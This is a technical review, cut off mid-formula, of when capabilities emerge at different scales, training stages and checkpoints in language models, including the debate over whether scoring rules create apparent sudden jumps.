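# Whether capabilities emerge at different times across tasks in language models

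## What it means for a capability to emerge, and when

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). People use it to do a task by phrasing the task so that the right answer is the natural continuation. Models become able to do some tasks before others. For example, a model may copy a string of letters perfectly but fail to add two three-digit numbers, and a larger model may add correctly but do no better than guessing on a law exam. *Emergence* is the change from failure to success on a task. Emergence is *staggered* when this change happens at different points for different tasks in the same model or family of models.

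Saying when a capability emerges on a given task requires deciding what counts as success and how to measure time.

### How a model is made

A new language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of parameters, which are numbers initially set at random. During *pretraining*, the developer feeds it text, and a procedure called backpropagation adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The model learns facts this way, such as that apples grow on trees (an example from an explainer by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University), and a good deal of grammar, because both help it predict text. Its average prediction error, called the *loss*, falls smoothly as developers add parameters, text and computing power, but its scores on individual tasks change much less smoothly.

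Pretraining can take weeks, and developers save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, along the way. Researchers who have the checkpoints can test them in sequence to see when a skill appears. *Scale* is the size of the training effort, measured in parameters, tokens, and computation. Researchers count computation in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token.

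*Post-training* comes next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on worked examples of good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards outputs that pass some check, such as having the correct final answer to a mathematics problem. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models are pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge ("midtraining"), then on 50 or 100 billion to handle long documents, and finally put through SFT, DPO and RL. The team released the checkpoints from every stage, which makes the Olmo models convenient for studying when capabilities emerge.

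### The 2022 definition and its thresholds

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". This is the most common definition in the academic literature, according to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. The idea goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson on how new properties appear in systems as they grow.

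Wei and colleagues pictured a model's score on a task staying near chance as scale increases until some critical size, then climbing well above it, in a way nobody could have predicted from the small models alone. As CSET points out, their one-sentence definition includes neither the suddenness nor the unpredictability, although the paper plainly relies on both. Taken literally, the definition would also cover an ability that improved slowly from nothing. Whether the jumps are real or come from the way researchers score the answers is a separate dispute. Questions of timing need only the bare definition, which is that models fail at one size and succeed at a larger one.

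The training compute at which a capability emerges varies widely by task. In *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a blog post about the paper, Wei and Tay (2022) put the rise above chance at more than 10²² training FLOPs for arithmetic and for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They put it at more than 10²⁴ for Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell a word's intended meaning from its surroundings. The paper itself gives finer figures.

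| Task | First model above chance | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
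| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Word in Context required about a hundred times as much computation as three-digit addition. The blog post's round figure for MMLU, "above 10²²", is correct as a lower bound but somewhat low. Models trained with about that much computation still scored no better than chance, and scores rose above chance only at 3 to 5 × 10²³, more than ten times the figure for three-digit addition.

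These numbers are imprecise because developers train only a few sizes of each model. A threshold can lie anywhere between the largest size that failed and the smallest that succeeded. For Word in Context in the PaLM family, it is somewhere between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. Failure at one scale also doesn't prove that a larger model of the same general design would fail. The full-size GPT-3 scored no better than chance on Word in Context, and the OpenAI team suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed a different design. PaLM kept the ordinary design and later succeeded at the task with about eight times as much computation.

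The scale at which an ability emerges also depends on the model family and how it was trained. Wei and colleagues say explicitly that it is not a fixed property of the ability. GPT-3 could do the arithmetic benchmark at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, PaLM beat chance at 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data, with more code and more languages, and differences in architecture may explain PaLM's advantage, but nobody has run the very expensive experiment that would separate the two.

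Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* became a standard reference for the number of such abilities. It lists 67 tasks from BIG-Bench, 51 MMLU subjects, 7 single tasks from other papers, and 12 prompting strategies that help only large models. The list clearly shows abilities emerging at different scales within one model family. Seven MMLU subjects, including anatomy and high-school psychology, emerge in the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, and the other 44 only at 70 billion. The total of 137 deserves less weight because it depends on how finely benchmarks are divided. Counting MMLU as one ability would remove 50 entries. The list is also based on test scores, and Berti and colleagues note that for most entries nobody has checked whether a distinct internal mechanism accompanies the improvement.

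### Three clocks

So far, we have used only model size to say when an ability emerged. There are two other ways to measure this, and the results of the three do not always match.

On the *scale clock*, a researcher compares fully trained models from one family in order of scale and finds the first that can do the task. The answer can depend on whether scale is measured in parameters or training computation. Gopher and Chinchilla both rose above chance on a good part of MMLU at about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, but Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters. It used a similar amount of computation because it was trained on much more text.

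The *token clock* runs inside a single training run. The researcher fixes one model, tests its checkpoints in order, and records how much text it had seen when it first succeeded. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, write this down exactly. For a task τ and a model *m*, with accuracy *a* at training step *t* and a chosen threshold θ, the emergence time is

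$$t^*_\tau(m) = \min\{\,t : a_{\tau,m}(t) > \theta\,\}$$

or in words, the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes the threshold. They sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens and used the results to compare the order in which models learn tasks. With that spacing, two skills that appear tens of billions of tokens apart can still get the same date.

Capabilities can emerge as model size or training time increases, and there is decent evidence that both matter mainly because they lower the loss. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) followed the checkpoints of OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, predicted performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks regardless of model size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024)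 reports a similar result from checkpoints of three model sizes. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three stayed at chance until the loss had dropped to about 2.2, then improved along the same curve. On this view, a small model after long training and a large one after short training score alike if their losses match.

The match can't be perfect, however. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) fixed the amount of training computation and varied how they split it between parameters and text. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, so 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs can train a model of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or a model of a billion parameters on a billion tokens. Questions of factual knowledge favoured more parameters and code favoured more text, whereas every task would do best at the same split if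 scores depended only on overall loss. Some of the difference came from the mixture of training data, but some remained when they compared the two skills at equal shares of relevant data. They measured the loss on correct answers and did not record when abilities emerged, so their results give a reason to expect a somewhat different order of emergence on the scale clock and the token clock, but do not demonstrate it.

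The *stage clock* dates a capability by the stage of training at which it appears: base model, SFT, DPO or RL. It gives the order in which capabilities appear but not the distance between them, because the stages differ enormously in size and kind. For the 7-billion Olmo 3 model, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists about 6 trillion tokens of pretraining, against roughly 200,000 answer pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for RL in the version trained to reason step by step. The order of the stages also varies between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through post-training. OLMo 2 goes from SFT to DPO to RL, while the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 puts RL before DPO and adds a final alignment stage, so "it appeared at DPO" means something different for each. Olmo 3 branches, with separate lines for reasoning and for conversation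 and another that goes from the base model straight to RL. Ettinger and colleagues also deliberately put instructions and reasoning traces into midtraining, so their base model has already been trained on some of what post-training is supposed to teach. Pretraining loss is not much help as a common measure across these stages, since DPO and RL optimise other quantities.

In the GPT-3 family, the order in which two capabilities emerge depends on whether it is measured by model scale or by training stage. The two capabilities are scoring above chance on MMLU and following users' instructions, as judged by human raters. Instruction following emerges at a much smaller scale. Wei and colleagues recount that a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by post-training GPT-3, was rated above much larger models, whereas GPT-3 did not exceed chance on MMLU until 175 billion parameters.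 But above-chance performance on MMLU emerges at an earlier training stage. The 175-billion-parameter base model achieves it with a few examples in the prompt and no post-training, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model needed supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before raters preferred it.

The comparison is a bit rough, because beating other models in a rater's judgement is a different test from beating chance. The size at which instruction following appears also depends on the training method. FLAN, a Google method that fine-tunes models on many tasks phrased as instructions, hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at about 68 billion. That is still well below 175 billion, so the order reverses even with this less favourable figure. The reversal makes sense because the scale at which a capability emerges mostly reflects how much capacity the task demands,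 while the stage at which it emerges reflects what sort of training brings it out.

### Self-models

Researchers now try to determine when various abilities emerge, and some of these abilities concern the model itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) groups several of them under self-knowledge: a model's ability to judge whether its own answer is right, predict its own behaviour, describe a learned habit that was never stated in training, and detect a concept that an experimenter has added to its internal activations.

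A *self-model* is an internal representation of the system's own states, knowledge or dispositions that it uses to predict or describe itself. A model can describe itself accurately without one, since a model that has read a great deal about language models could describe itself fairly well by describing language models in general. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) therefore separates self-modelling from inference that relies on outside information, and defines introspection as reasoning, inside the network, over the model's own policy (its tendencies to produce one output rather than another). *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes modelling oneself well from being aware of one's own processing, and counts only the latter as introspection.

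The *unified self-model claim* is that a model uses one shared representation for many self-related tasks, rather than a separate skill for each. This is stronger than claiming that the model has some self-knowledge. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes as a criterion that making a decision and reporting on it share computational structure. This comes close to what the unified claim needs, but it links only one kind of report to one kind of decision. The unified claim also requires shared structure across different tasks, from judging one's own answers to detecting a planted concept.

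If a single representation supported all of these abilities, they should emerge at around the same time, once it had formed, except where a task also needs another skill that develops later. Abilities that emerge far apart and in no common order would fit better with a collection of separate skills, though timing alone can't establish either explanation.

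## How the scoring rule changes when a capability appears

The measured emergence time of a capability depends on the rule chosen to score the model's output. Two common rules are all-or-nothing. *Exact match* gives one point if every token of the answer is right and none otherwise, so a sum with one wrong digit scores the same as a completely wrong answer. *Multiple-choice grade* gives one point if the model puts more probability on the right option than on any other, however small the margin. Other rules give partial credit. *Token edit distance* counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the model's answer. The *Brier score* measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth.

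Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that all-or-nothing scoring rules produce many of the sudden jumps that Wei and colleagues had described. They disputed that the change from failure in small models to success in larger ones is sharp and unpredictable, but not that it occurs.

Suppose a model's average loss per token falls smoothly, as a power law in the number of parameters. The probability of producing the right token is the exponential of minus the loss, so it rises smoothly too. But if a task requires a whole string of right tokens, the probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each token. That product can stay near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply, even without an abrupt change inside the model.

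### One curve, three emergence times

Let *q* be the probability that the model gets the next token right, given that all the earlier ones were right. It gets the first token right with probability *q*, the first two with probability *q* × *q*, and an answer of *r* tokens with probability

$$P(\text{exact match}) = q^r$$

Schaeffer and colleagues derived this formula by assuming that errors at different positions are independent, which they admit is false. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, derive it without that assumption by making *q* conditional on the earlier steps, as above. The formula still requires *q* to be the same at every position. If *q* varies, the formula becomes the product of its values at each position.

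The slope of the curve is *r* *q*^(*r*−1), which explains why the capability seems to appear suddenly. For a 20-token answer, raising the per-token accuracy *q* from 50% to 51% adds practically nothing to the score, while raising it from 96.6% to 97.6% adds about ten points.

Now take three tasks that differ only in the length of their answers, which are 1, 5 and 20 tokens. Suppose the error per token is the same for all of them and falls with the number of parameters *N* like this:

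$$1 - q = 0.5\,\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-1/2}$$

Suppose the model gets half its tokens right at size *N*₀, and each fourfold increase in size halves its error rate. If 50% exact match counts as success (a different threshold would change when each capability appears), the five-token task requires a per-token accuracy of *q* = 0.5^(1/5), or about 87.1%. The model reaches the corresponding error rate of 12.9% at about 15 *N*₀. The 20-token task requires an error rate of 3.4%, which the model reaches at about 215 *N*₀.

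| Model size | Per-token accuracy | 1-token answer | 5-token answer | 20-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N*₀ | 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 15 *N*₀ | 87% | 87% | 50% | 6% |
| 215 *N*₀ | 97% | 97% | 84% | 50% |

Under exact match, the three tasks reach 50% at model sizes that differ by up to a factor of 215, although they share one underlying curve. If you score them by the share of tokens that are right, all three reach 50% at *N*₀. For long answers, the size required under exact match grows roughly with the square of the length, and a flatter curve makes the spread much wider. With an exponent of −1/4 instead of −1/2, the 20-token task would not reach 50% until about 46,000 *N*₀.

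The later dates are real for anyone who needs a complete, correct answer. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a bank account number that is 95% correct is useless. But the example shows that a wide gap between two emergence times isn't enough to infer that the model learned two separate skills. That inference first requires checking whether the later task simply needs a longer answer.

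Multiple-choice grade works differently, and here the argument seems weaker to me than it is for exact match... 

On a single question with two options, the score jumps from 0 to 1 as the right option's probability rises from 49% to 51%. But a benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, and the average jumps only if many of them pass 50% at about the same model size. Otherwise, the average rises gradually.

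### Rescoring the same outputs

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 and its post-trained version, InstructGPT, in the four sizes then available through OpenAI's public interface, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They showed the models two worked examples and asked for the product of two 2-digit numbers or the sum of two 4-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed near zero as model size increased, then jumped. When the team rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with size.

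If the argument is right, a small model's exact-match score should also be tiny but not zero. The lowest nonzero score on a test of *n* questions is 1/*n*, so a short test can't distinguish a tiny success rate from zero. In the worked example, the model of size *N*₀ gets 3% of five-token answers right, but it would still score zero on a 20-question test slightly more than half the time. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions and found that every model scored above chance on both tasks. Scores also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected from *q*^*r*.

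This is the most convincing part of the paper because the outputs stay fixed and only the scoring changes. However, four model sizes are few for judging whether a curve is smooth, and both tasks are arithmetic, where it is natural to give partial credit for each correct digit.

The team also created sudden jumps in image models, where nobody had reported emergence, by changing the metric. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed the same pattern when they got credit only for classifying several in a row correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a sudden jump, but not that it did so in any particular language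 model.

### BIG-Bench's two scores

To go beyond GPT-3, Schaeffer and colleagues needed a way to find jumps in published results, and they borrowed one from BIG-Bench. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, the paper that introduced this benchmark with 204 tasks from 442 contributors, has two scores for the shape of a scaling curve. *Breakthroughness* is high when performance stays flat and then leaps. If *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the scores of successively larger models, it is

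$$B = \frac{\pm\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

with a plus sign if the best score belongs to a larger model than the worst score, and a minus sign otherwise. *Linearity* has the same numerator but divides by the root of the *mean* squared step. The difference matters because a single huge step raises the mean a great deal and the median hardly at all.

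If five models score 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, every step is 25 points, so breakthroughness and linearity are both 4. If they score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100% instead, the median step is one point, so breakthroughness rises to 100, while linearity falls to about 2. Berti and colleagues likewise explain a breakthroughness of 100 as a total range 100 times the median step.

Breakthroughness can be high even when the total gain is small. Scores of 25.0, 25.1, 25.0, 25.1 and 27.0% give a value of 20, five times that of the steady climb from 0 to 100%, although they rise by only two points. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore treated a high value only as a hint of emergence and checked it against Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities.

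Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed any emergence by the formula, and 4 by the hand-made list. Two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the abilities on the list. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of all tasks these two metrics score, because if they score most tasks, they will account for most emergent abilities on any theory. The team's stronger point is that BIG-Bench often scores the same task by several metrics, and the other metrics mostly did not jump.

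They also pointed out that, with so many combinations of task, metric and model family to look through, a few will look emergent by chance. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families make some 88,000 combinations, though the paper gives the total as around a million.

Finally, they took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared.

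Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more careful. Its limitations section states that it does not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that *some* of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other researchers thought a good deal of emergence remained even after this argument. Berti and colleagues reject the idea that emergent abilities "evaporate" when the metric changes, and name modular arithmetic, the periodic table and two translation tasks as cases where performance remains unpredictable.

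### The reply from pretraining loss

The most direct reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, which found the loss threshold of about 2.2. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight of these, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start of training. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school mathematics set GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Scores on these four stayed flat until the loss fell to the threshold.

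Question format does not explain the split. RACE, a reading test, uses multiple-choice exam questions with examples in the prompt, as MMLU does, yet RACE scores rose from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains it, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires the model to know the answer.

Du and colleagues tried two continuous metrics on MMLU and C-Eval. One of them, the probability that the model assigned to the correct option, stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the threshold, then rose. If Schaeffer's explanation covered these benchmarks, a continuous metric should have turned the flat stretch into a slope.

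The other was the Brier score, the metric that had made LaMDA's jumps disappear. For one question with *C* options, it is

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{C}(p_k - a_k)^2$$

where *p* is the model's probability for an option and *a* is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A benchmark's score is the average over its questions. Lower is better. This score did improve before the threshold, which looks at first like a win for Schaeffer. But consider a model that knows nothing and always gives 25% to each of four options. Its score is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that knows just as little and always bets everything on option A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 merely by learning to hedge. Only scores below 0.75 beat uniform guessing, and the models got there only after the loss had passed the threshold.

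Du and colleagues then applied this argument to the LaMDA result. The four tasks have 2, 2, 4 and 5 options. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, uniform guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, and only the largest LaMDA model beats those values. In that case, the smooth curves mostly show models getting better at guessing. The division is Du and colleagues' conjecture, but it fits the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues give for two-option questions.

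They make a similar objection to *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, the OPT study, which had found smooth progress on BIG-Bench by measuring the perplexity of the correct answers. That perplexity can fall because the model has got better at English, in which case the perplexity of the wrong answers falls too. In the OPT data, both fell together and separated only towards the end of training. The perplexity of the correct answers therefore doesn't show whether a model can tell them from the wrong ones, which is what a multiple-choice test measures.

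The two sides mainly disagree about whether the error on the answer's tokens falls smoothly. Schaeffer's argument assumes that it does. The pretraining loss falls smoothly, but it is an average over every token in the training text, so the error on one particular letter in one kind of exam question need not follow it. In Du and colleagues' data, it doesn't. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) observes that the dispute is partly about what a metric means for mastery of the task, and not only about its mathematical form.

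### A new definition of emergence

On the strength of these results, Du and colleagues proposed to define emergence by loss instead of size: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. In symbols, if guessing counts as zero, performance is

$$\begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *L* is the loss, *η* is the threshold, and *f* rises as the loss falls. The older definition by size then follows from a scaling law. If loss falls with model size as *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α, where *L*∞ is the loss that no amount of scale removes and *N*₀ is now a fitted constant, the ability appears once

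$$N \ge N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

The experiment with continuous metrics answers Schaeffer's objection, at least for MMLU and C-Eval. Changing the axis to loss can't have produced the result, because loss falls steadily as models grow or train for longer, so a stretch that is flat in one plot is also flat in the other. Small samples don't explain it either, since MMLU has 14,042 questions and a score from random guessing would typically vary by less than half a percentage point.

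The evidence is weaker for mathematics. Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by exact match, on 1,319 questions that take several steps of reasoning. On such questions, a score that follows *q*^*r* would stay near zero while the model improved. The shared threshold of 2.2 may therefore have different causes for the exams and for mathematics.

The new definition, by contrast, requires neither the sharpness nor the unpredictability that Schaeffer and colleagues disputed. Like the one-sentence definition of 2022, it includes abilities that grow slowly. Du and colleagues' curves are flat up to the threshold and then rise gradually. These curves support unpredictability more than sharpness, because extrapolating from the flat part would have forecast no progress.

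The definition gives a better way to compare when capabilities appear in models of different sizes, since it treats the models as equally far along when their losses match. But losses can't be compared directly between laboratories, because they depend on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. For example, a loss of 2.2 in Du and colleagues' models isn't equivalent to a loss of 2.2 in Llama.

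Other studies have looked for abrupt change using continuous measures that don't involve a task. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several statistics, such as word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time, and interprets this as a sign of real reorganisation. If that holds up, it makes sudden change in a model more plausible, but it doesn't show when any particular capability appears.

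### How far smooth measures forecast task scores

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that developers who want to forecast performance should use metrics that change gradually, or a very large test. If they are right, developers should be able to predict what larger models can do from smooth quantities measured on small ones, but later results are mixed.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier project's results on 46 tasks and asked how often the score follows a simple curve in the loss, of the form

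$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where *y* is the task score and *x* the loss on a held-out text. It did so on 18 tasks, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into several kinds of trouble: scores that got worse with scale, scores that rose and fell, scores too noisy to read, scores with no trend, and "breakthrough" curves that stay flat and then rise. Only the last of these is emergence in the usual sense, so the result does not mean that 61% of tasks emerge suddenly. It means that a smooth loss often fails to deliver a smooth task score.

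The choice of held-out text also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of mostly web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the RedPajama models looked better for a given loss when the held-out text was C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was computer code. The task scores were the same in both comparisons. This makes any emergence date read off a loss curve less reliable, because the order of two models can depend on which text is used to measure the loss.

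Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that two projects had both tested, and three behaved differently in the two sets of results. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, where the questions had more answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project found no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. A capability can seem never to emerge if researchers haven't trained models on both sides of the point where it appears. The study reuses data from only two projects, and Lourie and colleagues say their finding describes current practice and that better methods might overturn it.

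*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarizes the later literature similarly. Choosing the metric carefully removes some but not all of the irregularity, and loss tracks capability well as long as the training data stay the same.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, try to get around the problem by measuring something closer to the task. They give the model an expert's written solution, rather than asking it to produce its own, and record how well it predicts each of the expert's tokens from the ones before. A model that can't yet finish a proof may still predict the right next step once it is given the previous ones. They combine ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens to build 80 candidate *proxy metrics*. One, for example, counts how often the expert's token was among the five the model ranked most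 likely, and gives common tokens more weight.

A combination of proxies, fitted on other benchmarks, ranked finished models well. Across 18 models and six hard reasoning benchmarks, its average rank correlation with the real scores was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Loss on general web text had a correlation of 0.36. A single proxy chosen on the other benchmarks averaged 0.54, and even the best single proxy picked with hindsight averaged 0.62.

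The more relevant test for emergence times follows one model through training. Patel and colleagues fitted their curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, then forecast its accuracy at 1.4 million steps on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Forecasts from the proxies had an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for a forecast from compute.

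| Benchmark | Error of proxy forecast | Error of loss forecast | Error of compute forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |

*(Percentage points; five of the ten benchmarks.)*

Results varied a good deal around the average, and the proxies gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues describe them as comparable to the winner on the rest, which is generous for ARC Easy and OpenBookQA, where they missed by 5 and 7 points and a simpler method was almost exact. The forecasts also come from one training run of one model, so they can't show how much the results would change with another random seed.

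The team in this study predicted scores at the end of training, not emergence times, and did so on fairly easy benchmarks. On the hard reasoning benchmarks, they showed that the proxies themselves follow a smooth curve during pretraining, with small errors when extrapolated to about four times the computation. They did not show that this curve predicts when accuracy on those benchmarks will rise above its floor.

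## How thresholds, prompts and hidden progress change the date of emergence

Even with a fixed scoring rule, the date a capability seems to emerge depends on what score counts as success. The choice of threshold can change which of two tasks a model seems to learn first.

### Where a curve crosses the threshold

Suppose the error on a task falls with scale as a power law. If *x* stands for scale (parameters, tokens or computation), then

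$$\text{error}(x) = L + C\,x^{-a}$$

Here *L* is a floor that no amount of scale removes, *C* sets the size of the error above the floor, and *a* sets how fast it falls. The task emerges when the error reaches a threshold *e*. Put *e* on the left-hand side, subtract *L* and divide by *C*, and the result is *x*^(−*a*) = (*e* − *L*)/*C*. So the crossing point is

$$x = \left(\frac{C}{e - L}\right)^{1/a}$$

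In the single-author preprint *Coupled Scaling*, Wang (2026) uses this formula to show that a difference in any one of *C*, *a* or *L* can change the order in which tasks cross the threshold. Changing only the threshold can also change the order, even if both curves stay the same.

Suppose task A has an error of *x*^(−1/4) and task B has an error of 4*x*^(−1/2), both with no floor. The example starts at *x* = 16 because for smaller *x* the formula for B gives an error above 100%.

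| Threshold | Accuracy required | Task A emerges at | Task B emerges at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 39 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 256 | 256 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10,000 | 1,600 |

Task A starts with a lower error than task B but improves more slowly. Cutting A's error to a quarter takes 256 times the scale, whereas B needs only 16 times. The two curves meet at *x* = 256, where both errors are 25%. A therefore emerges first if the error threshold is above 25%, and B emerges first if it is below 25%. Neither order is more correct than the other, so the claim that A emerges before B needs a stated threshold unless A's error is lower than B's at every scale.

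The floor matters most for strict thresholds. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 8% of a benchmark's questions, so that *L* = 0.08, and let *C* = 1 and *a* = 1/2. The flawed key delays emergence from about 6 to about 10 with a threshold of 0.4, and from 100 to 2,500 with a threshold of 0.1. A threshold of 0.05 is below the floor, so the capability never emerges, however good the model gets.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

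All these thresholds are *absolute*, meaning that the same level of accuracy applies to every model. Liu and colleagues compared them with a *relative* threshold, under which a task emerges at the first checkpoint where the model reaches a set fraction of its own best score on that task.

Absolute and relative thresholds can give different dates of emergence for the same model. Suppose four successive checkpoints score 10, 27, 30 and 30% on one task, and 0, 40, 60 and 90% on another. With an absolute threshold of 35%, the second task emerges at the second checkpoint and the first task never does. With a relative threshold of nine-tenths of the best score, the first task needs 27% and emerges at the second checkpoint, while the second task needs 81% and emerges at the fourth checkpoint.

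Under a relative threshold, the date of emergence is the point at which a model has nearly finished improving, even if its final score is very low. Liu and colleagues suspect that the order of tasks agreed much less well between models under relative thresholds because a weak model can pass early without being able to do the task. The date can also change if training continues. If the best score rises from 40% to 80%, the required score doubles, and the recorded date may move much later.

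Absolute thresholds are hard to compare across tasks because guessing earns different scores on different tasks. A model can get 50% on yes-or-no questions by guessing, but not on open-ended questions. A score of 80% is 60% of the way from chance to a perfect score on yes-or-no questions, compared with 73% on questions with four options. Researchers can rescale the scores so that guessing counts as zero, but this changes the threshold and therefore the dates of emergence.

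### Gaps between checkpoints

As with model sizes, the recorded date is only the end of an interval, which starts at the last checkpoint that failed. The checkpoints that Liu and colleagues sampled stand about 50 billion tokens apart on average. (Their paper gives the spacing as about 20 billion, which would take some 50 checkpoints.)

Widely spaced checkpoints produce false ties. With checkpoints at 100 and 150 billion tokens, for example, tasks that cross the threshold at 110 and 145 billion get the same date. False ties affect any test of whether simple skills emerge before the complex ones built from them. Liu and colleagues count a tie as agreeing with the expected order, so wide spacing makes their hypothesis easier to confirm.

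Widely spaced checkpoints also make gradual progress look sudden. If there are no checkpoints between 105 and 145 billion tokens, a steady climb from 10% to 90% over that interval looks the same as a sudden jump.

Closer spacing also gives a model more chances to pass by luck, which can make the first passing checkpoint misleading. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 45%, and it must score above a threshold of 50% on a fresh test of 100 questions at each checkpoint. It will pass any one test about 13% of the time, and the chance that it passes at least once in ten checkpoints is roughly three in four. Larger tests help, and so does requiring the score to stay above the threshold for several checkpoints in a row.

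### Fine-tuning brings emergence forward

A test score might not reflect what the model can do at that checkpoint, although the argument so far has assumed it does. A model could have most of what a task needs and still fail under the usual prompt.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for such models by training them a little on the task. They took checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, at 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and tested each with worked examples in the prompt ("few-shot") and again after fine-tuning. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical.

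Rather than pick a threshold, they fitted a line with a bend in it. If ℓ is the pretraining loss, then

$$\text{accuracy} = b + s\,\max(E - \ell,\,0)$$

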